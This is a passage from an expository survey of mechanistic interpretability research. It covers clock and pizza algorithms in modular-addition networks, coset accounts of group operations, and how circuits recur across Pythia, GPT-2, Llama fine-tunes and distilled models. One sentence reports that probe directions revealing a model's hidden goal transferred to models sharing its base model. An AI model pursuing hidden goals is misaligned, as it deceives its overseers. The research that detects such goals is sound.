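| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | −0.418 | −0.41 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | −0.651 | 1.30 |

Frequency 14 hardly distinguishes the right answer from answers 8 or 16 away. Frequency 35 rules out the answer 8 away, and frequency 52 rules out the one 16 away.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values did not affect accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything except those five reduced the error by 70 percent.

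Four more networks, trained from other seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but no two of the five networks shared more than one frequency. There are 56 possible frequencies, since k and 113 − k give the same cosine wave. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a simple network can add correctly with any prescribed frequencies if it is wide enough. The task therefore does not determine which frequencies a network uses, and they can vary by chance.

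### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention heads can do this, because they multiply values by attention weights and both depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition with 59 numbers, and gave some of them constant attention weights, which rule out this kind of multiplication. These networks still learned the task and still put the numbers on circles. But instead of adding the angles, they averaged the two points. The midpoint is

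cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, the midpoints of 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all lie in the direction of 12:30. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the other side of the centre, towards 6:30, but on the same line. These lines cut the circle into slices like those of a pizza. To recognize the line from either side, the network needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily produce. The resulting score is the clock's score with an extra factor:

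|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 12 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, so the right answer's lead over its neighbours is much smaller for 10 and 3. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, the factor is zero and all answers get the same score. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. A network can make up for this by using more circles, on which those pairs are not close to opposite.

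Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the two algorithms apart. They compared a network with constant attention with one that had ordinary, learned attention:

- **Dependence on a − b.** The score of the right answer varied strongly with a − b under constant attention and much less under learned attention. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less dependence, the networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.
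- **Symmetry.** Averaging treats a and b alike, so small changes to either point should affect the scores in the same way. They did so almost exactly in the network with constant attention, but not in the other.
- **A single circle.** When the researchers deleted all circles but one, the network with constant attention got every question wrong at certain values of a − b. The other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.
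- **Fit of the formulas.** The pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in each isolated circle's scores under constant attention, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula.

They then trained networks with various mixtures of constant and learned attention. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm, those with mostly learned attention learned the clock algorithm, and the boundary was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the clock algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues explain by saying that extra width helps the ordinary neurons more than it helps attention. Some networks appeared to combine both algorithms. So in this task, chance determines the frequencies, but a researcher who knows the network's design can largely predict how it combines the two numbers.

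These results cover only networks with clean circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity and cites seven studies, including that of Zhong and colleagues. But Zhong and colleagues found that only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers met their standard for a circle, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later work.

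### A dispute about rearrangements

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set in which any two elements combine to give another element and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks learn one algorithm for all groups. The algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. To score a possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix of c's inverse and adds up the diagonal, which gives the largest total when c is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations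 and the total is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested this on seven groups and two network designs, with four seeds for each combination, and trained 50 more networks on rearrangements of five objects. All the networks they analysed seemed to use the algorithm, but which representations they used, and how many, varied with the seed. The networks did not reliably use the simplest ones. The researchers suggested that there might still be a "periodic table" of features, from which each network uses a few.

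Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up with 128 networks for rearrangements of five objects and 100 for rearrangements of six, and found a different algorithm. Suppose we want to know whether two rearrangements, one after the other, move an object from place 5 to place 1. The first moves the object in place 5 to some place x. The second moves into place 1 whatever is in some place y. The object ends up in place 1 exactly when x and y are the same. One kind of neuron subtracts a number for x from a number for y (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5), so the result is zero only if they match. With five objects, there are 25 pairs of starting and final places, and checking them identifies the combined rearrangement without multiplying any matrices. The rearrangements that move an object from one given place to another form a coset.

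Most of the evidence for the matrix account also fitted the coset account. For example, the network's scores correlate with the predicted diagonal totals, but Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets would produce the same correlation. To distinguish the accounts, they changed the rule that the neurons use. An ordinary neuron outputs zero for negative totals, so it cannot tell a match from half of the mismatches. If the coset account is right, replacing this rule with an absolute value should improve the network's performance, and it did. The matrix account gave no reason to expect this improvement. The researchers also found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the one representation whose matrices are single numbers.

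Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts had missed part of the structure. The matrices are there, but they act on a small set of points by swapping them around. For rearrangements of four objects, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network faster than by trying every question. For rearrangements of five objects, they could guarantee at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of their networks, while the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. The improved explanation may still be missing something about the other 55 percent.

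### One algorithm for all the variants

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and one that leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

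This does not work directly for 59 or 113, because both are prime. But each circle still gives a rough clue. On the circle with frequency 14 and 113 numbers, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105, followed by 16 and 97. A neuron that responds to 0 on this circle therefore also responds to 8 and 16. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them. This is how frequencies 35 and 52 eliminated the wrong answers that frequency 14 left.

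Under the abstract account, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow with the logarithm of n, the size of the number set, so each doubling of n adds about the same number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention for many values of n, and a logarithmic curve fit the counts well. When n was 66, a size that allows exact cosets, the networks tended to use the frequencies that produce them. The researchers also replaced neurons with idealized waves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy often stayed at 100 percent.

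A network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses about n/2 frequencies instead of a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They also conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group, but they tested no groups between modular addition, which has very little structure, and rearrangements, which have the most.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, then challenged the distinction between clocks and pizzas in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had presented as typical examples, one of the clock and one of the pizza, and studied all the neurons that share a frequency as a group. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same filled disc, which is what averaging the two points produces, and the neurons responded most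 strongly when a and b were close together on the circle. The researchers concluded that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

This is strong evidence that the two networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. They still differ, because the final scores of the clock network depended much less on a − b than those of the pizza network. The same first step can lead to different results if later steps use it differently. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a new variant, in which the network receives the two points side by side instead of added together, and its neurons' inputs form a torus (the surface of a doughnut) rather than a disc.

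### Algorithmic cores

These accounts all started from a researcher's guess about the algorithm. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tried to find what networks share without such a guess. The method selects the directions in a network's activations that vary a lot and affect the output. A set of directions is a core if the network still performs the task when everything else is removed, and its performance drops to about chance when only the core is removed.

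Schiffman first trained three transformers to predict a sequence of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The networks' weights had almost nothing in common. Each network had a core of 3 dimensions out of 64, and the cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. But after a suitable change of coordinates, the cores matched with correlations of about 0.99, and their dynamics matched those of the process that had generated the sequences. Schiffman compares this to system drift in biology.

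Any network that does this task well has to keep track of the current symbol, and three numbers are enough to do that, which makes the agreement among the networks less surprising. Their similarities may therefore come from the task more than from anything about networks. The same concern applied to the negative feedback common to all biological clocks.

For addition with 53 numbers, Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers and asked how the core changes when one input increases by 1. Before grokking, the change had no clear pattern. At grokking, it became a set of rotations, although the method does not favour circles. The networks again differed in which rotations they used and how many.

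With further training, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. Schiffman attributes this to weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the right answer needs a total strength of 1. A single rotation of strength 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1, but four rotations of strength 1/4 have a total penalty of only 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, so weight decay favors spreading the strength over more rotations. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed small. The logarithmic rule for the number of frequencies may therefore depend on how long training lasts as well as on the task.

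By the same reasoning, networks should grok sooner when the set of numbers is larger, because more equivalent rotations are available. Schiffman confirmed this with 12 seeds per setting, after fitting two constants to the data. Networks trained with only 11, 13 or 17 numbers had not grokked after 50,000 steps.

### What the abstract description still predicts

Whether two of these networks have the same mechanism depends on the level of description:

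| Description | Do separately trained networks agree? | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | No | Everything about one network |
| Frequencies | Rarely | Which frequencies a network can't do without |
| How the network combines a and b | Mostly, if the design is the same | Which questions fail when circles are missing |
| Several circles that jointly single out the answer | Yes, in the networks studied most closely | Roughly how many frequencies a network learns |

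The most abstract description predicts how the number of frequencies grows, and an account of the equivalent solutions predicts how long grokking takes. But the description fits clocks, pizzas and networks with a torus equally well, so it can't predict any difference between them. It doesn't predict that a damaged pizza network fails on opposite pairs, or that removing frequency 14 cripples the main network of Nanda and colleagues but does not harm the four others, which don't use it.

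Some of the lost detail can be added back as a condition. For example, "Networks with mostly constant attention average the two points" is less general than the abstract algorithm, but its scope is known and it distinguishes the variants. It is also more useful to an engineer than a list of individual networks. The frequencies can't be added back this way, because nobody has found a design feature that determines them.

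### The limits of toy tasks

Modular addition is a favourable case for reaching agreement. Mathematicians already knew all the possible frequencies, so researchers could list the solutions before looking for them. The data were complete and free of noise, and each network had only one task to learn. Researchers trained the networks until they were nearly perfect, whereas a language model does many things fairly well. Even so, careful teams studied the same networks and disagreed for years about what they had found. Stander and colleagues, who could test every possible input, expected real models to be harder still.

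Some of the samples are also small. Nanda and colleagues compared five seeds of their main design, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda mostly used four per setting, and Schiffman used three to compare cores. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed hundreds of circuits, but for a single task.

A network trained only on modular addition may also solve it differently from one that learned arithmetic along with many other tasks. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours, rather than a separate circle for each. Researchers who knew only the toy networks would probably have looked for a circle of 12 for months and a circle of 7 for weekdays.

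Schiffman's method extends to larger models. In six released language models, from GPT-2 small to one with 32 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations controlled whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. Flipping it made GPT-2 medium write that "all men is created equal". For the task about Mary and John, the method found two cores in each model, one at the repeated name and one at the final word, which together had 16 to 143 dimensions. But finding a core doesn't identify the heads that produce it, and Schiffman acknowledges that showing a set of directions to be necessary and sufficient does not fully describe a mechanism. Researchers also have to define a task precisely before they can look for its core, and most of what a language model does has no such definition.

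## Comparing circuits across released language models

Researchers can train a small network on modular addition hundreds of times, but few can afford to train a large language model twice. So to find out whether a circuit occurs in more than one language model, they mostly compare models that companies and research groups have already released. These models differ in size, training data and design all at once, and some are modified copies of others.

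### What "the same circuit" could mean

Researchers usually identify an attention head by its layer and its number within the layer. The number is arbitrary, because two networks can contain the same heads in a different order and behave identically. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore asks what else two circuits could have in common. Neurophysiologists have a similar problem, since the details of a neural circuit vary from animal to animal. They match cells by the genes the cells use, by function, by timing and by connections. Trott proposes five axes of this kind for networks and uses induction heads as an illustration:

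| Axis | Two circuits correspond if their parts | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | Models of many sizes have them |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training | They develop along similar lines |
| Positional | lie at a similar depth in the network | They tend to have similar relative depths |
| Relational | connect to other parts in the same way | They work with a previous token head, by definition |
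| Configurational | occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations | Trott gives none |

Trott considers only the functional axis necessary. Matches on the others add confidence that two circuits are alike, and a mismatch on one of them can be informative. Each axis captures different details, so circuits can match on one and differ on another. For example, the small networks that added numbers on different circles did the same job with different configurations.

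### Previous token heads in 36 models

Trott tested two of the axes on the previous token head, which is about the simplest component. He used Pythia, a family of research language models whose developers also released copies saved during training. Pythia includes nine models, trained from different seeds, at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Trott ran ten English stories through each of these models at 16 points in its training and measured what share of its attention each head gave to the previous token.

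In all 36 models, heads with a strong preference for the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95 percent of the variation in how strong this preference was. In the larger models, the preference emerged slightly earlier, rose more steeply, and ended up stronger in the strongest heads.

The position of the heads varied more. In the smallest models, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Position varied even more between models of different sizes, though the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers. Someone who has studied one Pythia model can therefore predict fairly well when these heads will appear in another, but has to search that model to find where they are.

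The agreement on timing may be partly due to the Pythia models all being trained on the same data in batches of the same size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, warn that the gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of Pythia's training may affect what happens in these early steps. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, so the heads may not all have the same function.

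*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that a more complex component also began to form at similar points in training in two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million weights. The component is made up of heads that seem to help distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word.

Networks that develop the same component at the same time can still use it differently. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the predictions of Pythia models of the same size trained from different seeds. Between steps 16 and 256, the predictions became much more alike because the models were all learning how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the predictions diverged sharply as the models began to use the preceding text. They then slowly converged again, except for those of the smallest models, which ended up about as far apart as they had started. Trott's heads appeared midway through the period of divergence.

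### Earlier surveys

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* popularized the idea that a component forms at a predictable time in training. Every model it studied with more than one layer formed induction heads during a short phase early in training, when the model's ability to use earlier text also improved suddenly. The paper describes its evidence that these heads cause the improvement as fairly strong for small models and weaker for large ones. Large models have more heads, so other combinations of heads may form in the same phase and account for part of the improvement.

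In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons across five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. They recorded each neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and searched the other four versions for the neurons with the most correlated activations. Some neurons will match by chance among so many candidates, so they repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons and subtracted the correlations this produced. If a neuron's best matches correlate with it at 0.8 on average and the best mixtures at 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6.

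They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledged was arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1 percent, compared with about 4 percent in GPT-2 small. The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. One fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical texts.

The five versions had the same design and training data, so the share is probably lower between models that differ more. But comparing single neurons may underestimate what two networks have in common, because it misses any feature they represent with different combinations of neurons.

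*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at 154 points in training, on four tasks. One was the task about Mary and John. Another was to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The other two involved pronouns and subject-verb agreement. At each point, an automated search looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

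Most models learned a given task after a similar number of tokens, whatever their size, and the heads that the task depends on appeared at around the same time. Name movers, for example, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Later in training, individual heads often lost their role and others took it over, but the model still carried out the same steps. Larger models needed larger circuits for the same task.

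These results support the weak form of the universality hypothesis, which is about algorithms. They support it most strongly for circuits already described, because Tigges and colleagues identified heads by scoring them against known types. They would have had more trouble recognizing a model that solved the task with unfamiliar types of head.

The Pythia models also differed from GPT-2 small in one way. Their counterparts of its negative name movers lower the score of the wrong name, which helps the model, as in GPT-2 medium. Some Pythia models are about as small as GPT-2 small, so size probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

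Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how much attention heads vary by chance. They trained 26 model designs, 50 times each for those with two to eight layers and five times each for those with twelve. Using 100 texts, they matched each head in one network to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another network, then averaged the similarity over all the other networks of that design.

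In a network with eight layers, this average was about 1 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the end. Networks trained with weight decay had more consistent heads, especially in the deeper layers, and predicted about as well as networks trained without it. In the later layers, the least consistent heads tended to matter more for performance, though the correlations were small and noisy.

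The dip in the middle layers occurs partly because heads there are more distinctive and so harder to match. Heads in the first and last layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, so almost any of them will have a close counterpart in another network. Still, a researcher who has linked a behaviour to a particular middle-layer head should not expect to find the same head after retraining.

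### Circuits that models inherit

Trott's axes describe how two circuits are alike, but not why. In organisms, similarities may come from common descent or convergence. Many released models also have a common ancestor, because developers often fine-tune a finished model, called the base model, by training it further on conversations, computer code or mathematics.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, followed one circuit from a base model, Llama-7B, to three models derived from it. The task was to read which object is in which of seven boxes and then say what one of the boxes contains. Working backward from the answer, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups:

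1. Where the text first mentions the box in question, one group collects information about it.
2. Where the question repeats the box's label, another group picks up this information.
3. A third group carries it to the end of the text.
4. The last group uses it to attend to the right object, and copies that object into the answer.

The heads mainly pass along the position of the right object in the text. The GPT-2 small circuit that identifies the indirect object also uses positions.

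Prakash and colleagues then took the same 72 heads in each of the three fine-tuned models, without adjusting the selection, and replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small addition to the weights | 82% | 73% |
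| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all the weights | 82% | 72% |

Guessing would give 14 percent, and random sets of heads of the same size gave at most 1 percent. After training on arithmetic, the 72 heads alone did better than all of Llama-7B, but they did not account for all of the improvement. A new search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72.

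The team also copied activations from parts of the circuit in the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, and its performance improved. Similarly, biologists put a yeast protein into a fly and it still switched on genes. The copied activations worked in Llama-7B, so the models must represent the relevant information in a similar way.

Common descent supports very detailed predictions. Fine-tuning does not change the order of the heads, so even their numbers carry over, which is not true of models trained from different seeds. But the evidence comes from one model family and one task. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reviews other studies and similarly concludes that tools developed for a base model often work on its descendants, although fine-tuning can change the parts of a representation that safety training targets. In one of those studies,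 directions in the activations that revealed one model's hidden goal also worked for models with other hidden goals, but only if they shared its base model.

A model can also learn from another model's outputs, which is called distillation, and may not receive any of the teacher's weights. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a student with half as many layers, on two tasks from the survey by Tigges and colleagues. The circuit for choosing a later year survived, but its main contribution moved from layer 9 to layer 4, where one head has nearly the same attention pattern as its counterpart in the teacher (a correlation of 0.945). The circuit for Mary and John did not survive. The student prefers the wrong name on average, and although some of its induction heads still have a small effect, it has no working name movers.

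The paper's explanation is that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the student's layers. This is plausible because the circuit for Mary and John is a long chain in which each class of head depends on earlier ones. But two circuits in one pair of models are not enough to establish the explanation.

Ordinary distillation trains a student model only to match its teacher's answers, which the student can often do using a different mechanism. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trained small Llama models to imitate the teacher's circuit as well as its answers. These models consistently did better than students trained on outputs alone at tracking objects and at reasoning about other people's beliefs. A developer who wants a student to inherit a mechanism may therefore have to train for it.

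### Number features that arise independently

The best-studied case of convergence in language models is how they represent numbers. Models typically store each number from 0 to 999 as a single token with its own vector, called an embedding. When these embeddings are put in numerical order, some patterns repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different lengths, has a spike at each of these periods.

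Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the spikes in every system they examined, including transformers (such as GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek-V3), models with quite different designs, and older methods that learn only which words occur near each other. The spikes also appeared when they used no model and just counted how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than 53 or 97.

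A spike does not mean that a model can use the pattern. Fu and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of an embedding's entries, and asked it for the remainder after dividing a number by 2, 5 or 10. For 10, this is the last digit. They trained several models of about the same size on the same 10 billion tokens:

| System | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | Last digits the probe identified |
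|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 87% |
| Gated DeltaNet, a different modern design | Yes | 80% |
| word2vec, an older method | Yes | 36% |
| LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time | Yes, and stronger than the transformer's | About 10%, the rate for guessing |
| Frequencies of numbers in the text | Yes | About 10% |

(Fu and colleagues report these results on a scale on which guessing scores 0, here converted to ordinary accuracy.)

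They also proved that a model can have the spikes without the usable pattern. Suppose a model represents each number by a single value, the last digit plus B times the rest of the number. If B is 0, then 37 and 47 both have the value 7, and the last digit is easy to read. If B is 100, their values are 307 and 407, and the values for 38 through 46 fall between them. A linear probe can then do little better than guess, because no single range of values belongs to numbers ending in 7. But the spike at period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends only on how the average values for the ten last digits differ from one another. The spike is necessary for the usable pattern but not sufficient.

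To find out what produces the usable pattern, Fu and colleagues changed one thing at a time in their training runs. When they replaced the numbers in each text with those from another text, the probe's accuracy for the transformer fell from 87 to 36 percent. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its frequency, accuracy fell to chance, although the spikes remained. The LSTM learned the usable pattern after the researchers added connections that carry information past a layer, like the transformer's residual stream. Changing the training algorithm mattered less, lowering the transformer's accuracy from 87 to 75 percent.

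These experiments support a more specific prediction than a survey of existing models could. A new model trained on ordinary text should have the spikes, but it should have the usable pattern only if its design and data are suitable. The released models that Fu and colleagues tested, which ranged from 124 million to 671 billion weights, gave almost perfect results for all three periods.

The periods depend on the decimal system. When the researchers trained models only to add long numbers, the usable pattern appeared at periods 2, 5 and 10 for numbers in base 10 and at 3, 5 and 15 for numbers in base 15. A long number takes up several tokens, so the model has to compute each piece of the answer with carrying, which is a form of modular addition. When the numbers were short enough to be single tokens, the patterns depended on the seed and the training algorithm. The networks trained on addition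 with 113 numbers also learned different frequencies by chance. In ordinary text, the way people write numbers determines the periods.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. They compared number embeddings in eight models from three families (OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4) and ranked the frequencies in each by strength. The same 63 frequencies ranked highest in all eight models, whereas the rankings agreed less for a random selection of other word pieces. They also found that a probe trained on one layer of a model usually works on its other layers, except the first and last.

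The agreement is real but less striking than it sounds, because the researchers chose 63 as the largest number for which it was perfect. They also left out models with more than 30 billion weights because of hardware limits. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had reported that OLMo 2 32B, a model just above that size, did not follow the common pattern. Their phrase "almost perfectly universal" therefore describes a sample without the known exception. It also describes how the models store numbers, and Fu and colleagues' LSTM shows that two models can have similar frequencies even if only one can use those frequencies.

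### How alike are untrained models?

Similarity between trained models is evidence that they learned the same thing only if they were less similar before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, checked this as part of a comparison of 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is

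CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X is a table of one model's activations, with a row for each problem and each column's average subtracted. Y is the same table for the other model. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1 and is high if problems that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other.

With only one activation per problem, CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose three problems produce the activations 1, 0 and −1 in one model and 10, 0 and −10 in another. CKA is then 1, because the second set is the first multiplied by 10. If the second model's activations are instead 1, −2 and 1, CKA is 0. CKA doesn't change when a model's activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled, and it can compare models with different numbers of activations.

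Pairs of trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for pairs of untrained models with random weights. A second measure, the overlap between a problem's nearest neighbours in the two models, was also lower for trained pairs (0.435) than for untrained pairs (0.592). Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture that transformers share, and that training makes models less alike.

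One likely reason is that a network with random weights mostly passes on whatever similarities exist among its inputs, so two such networks will group the same problems in much the same way, though neither has learned anything. CKA can also be misleadingly high when there are few problems relative to the number of activations, as Usama and Chang acknowledge. So a CKA of 0.6 or even 0.8 between two trained models is not by itself evidence that they learned similar things.

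The same caution applies to Usama and Chang's inference about interpretability. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that input-processing circuits should transfer between models and reasoning circuits should not. But 0.875 is barely above the 0.864 for untrained models, so it is weak evidence for shared circuits. The 0.274 does not rule out a shared algorithm either, since the networks that learned modular addition used the same method on different circles.

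A similar problem affects one of Bali and colleagues' results. They found that the residual stream varies less between seeds than the attention heads do, but they measured the stream with CKA and the heads by their attention patterns. Some of the stream's apparent stability may come from this difference in measures.

Models can also be alike because they fail in the same way. Usama and Chang found a higher CKA on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly, while other problems can be solved in several ways. This explanation is post hoc, but it could be tested on other subjects with few correct methods, such as formal logic.

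### Why sixteen models are not sixteen cases

Suppose researchers found the same circuit in all 16 models that Usama and Chang compared. The models come from eight families, and five are versions of Qwen, three are Llama models and three are Gemma models. All 16 are transformers trained largely on text written by people, and anything they have in common could be the cause of the shared circuit.

Statisticians have a formula for a simple version of this problem. If n cases all correlate with one another to the same degree r, an average over them is about as reliable as an average over

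n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent cases. With 16 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 16/8.5, or about two. Nobody knows the right value of r for circuits, and it surely differs from one circuit to another. But even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce 16 models to about six.

Models that share a feature of their design or data can still be independent in the respect that matters. What a comparison can establish depends on what differs between the models:

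| Models compared | What they share | What the comparison can test |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its fine-tuned versions | Starting weights, design and most training data | Whether a circuit survives further training |
| Seeds of one design | Design and data | Whether the circuit depends on chance |
| Sizes within one suite, such as Pythia | Data and training method | Whether it depends on size |
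| Released models from different families | Usually the transformer design and much public text | Whether it recurs under the conditions common today |
| Different designs, or one design on altered data | Whatever the researchers choose to keep the same | Which conditions it depends on |

Prakash and colleagues' four models therefore count as one case of the circuit's origin, just as all mammals count as one case of the origin of hair. Studying more descendants of Llama-7B would not add another. The nine training runs of a Pythia model, each with a different seed, are nine separate origins, but all under the same conditions.

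A common cause is a problem only for some generalizations. Someone predicting whether next year's transformer, trained on English text, will have induction heads can rely on what today's transformers share, as long as the new model shares it too. It is a problem for someone who concludes that any network that predicts text well must have the same features. The spikes in number embeddings, for example, recur in models with very different designs, but their cause is in the text, so they would presumably change in a model trained on text with another number system. Štefánik and colleagues similarly leave open whether their results hold for models trained mainly on Chinese or Japanese, in which people often group large numbers by ten thousands.

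Researchers also cannot draw a representative sample from released models. Trott observes that developers build models for particular research or commercial purposes, and that nobody designed the existing set to cover the range of possible models. Few developers release models trained from several seeds or copies saved during training, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from Pythia. A circuit found in every available model may still be absent from designs that nobody has had a reason to build.

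Trott argues that even once programs can quickly find the circuits in any new model, so that developers can examine it directly instead of extrapolating from others, researchers will still need a way to describe how the results from many models agree and differ. Trott suggests working towards a kind of family tree of models that predicts which pairs share which mechanisms. Such a tree would have to record more than which models derive from which. DistilGPT-2 was distilled from GPT-2 but kept only one of the two circuits that researchers checked, while Gated DeltaNet and the transformer both learned to represent the last digit in a usable form despite having no common ancestor.

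## Mathematical tests of simplified circuit descriptions

A family tree of models and the mechanisms they share would need a test of whether a simple description fits a given network. Comparing outputs is too weak, because two networks can reach the same answers by different routes. Stricter tests mostly rely on causal abstraction, a formal relation in which interventions on a simple model have the same effects as corresponding interventions on a complex one. Researchers had used the idea to analyse weather patterns and human brains before *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) turned it into a general method for studying neural networks.

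### The interchange test

The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, and pairs each intermediate quantity in the algorithm with a place in the network. To check a pairing, the researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the activations at that place with those from another input, the source. The researcher then makes the same replacement for the paired quantity in the algorithm. If the two outputs agree for every base and source, and for every intermediate quantity, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Replacing activations in this way is ordinary patching, but researchers usually patch to see whether a component matters, whereas here the network's output must match the algorithm's prediction exactly.

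Take two networks that add three numbers, a, b and c. The AB network stores a + b and then adds c. The AC network stores a + c in the same place and then adds b. Their ordinary outputs never differ. Suppose a researcher proposes that both networks store a + b, and tests this with the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7):

| | Stored value, from the source | Number added to it, from the base | Output |
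|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed description | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 | 12 |
| AB network | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 | 12 |
| AC network | 4 + 7 = 11 | 2 | 13 |

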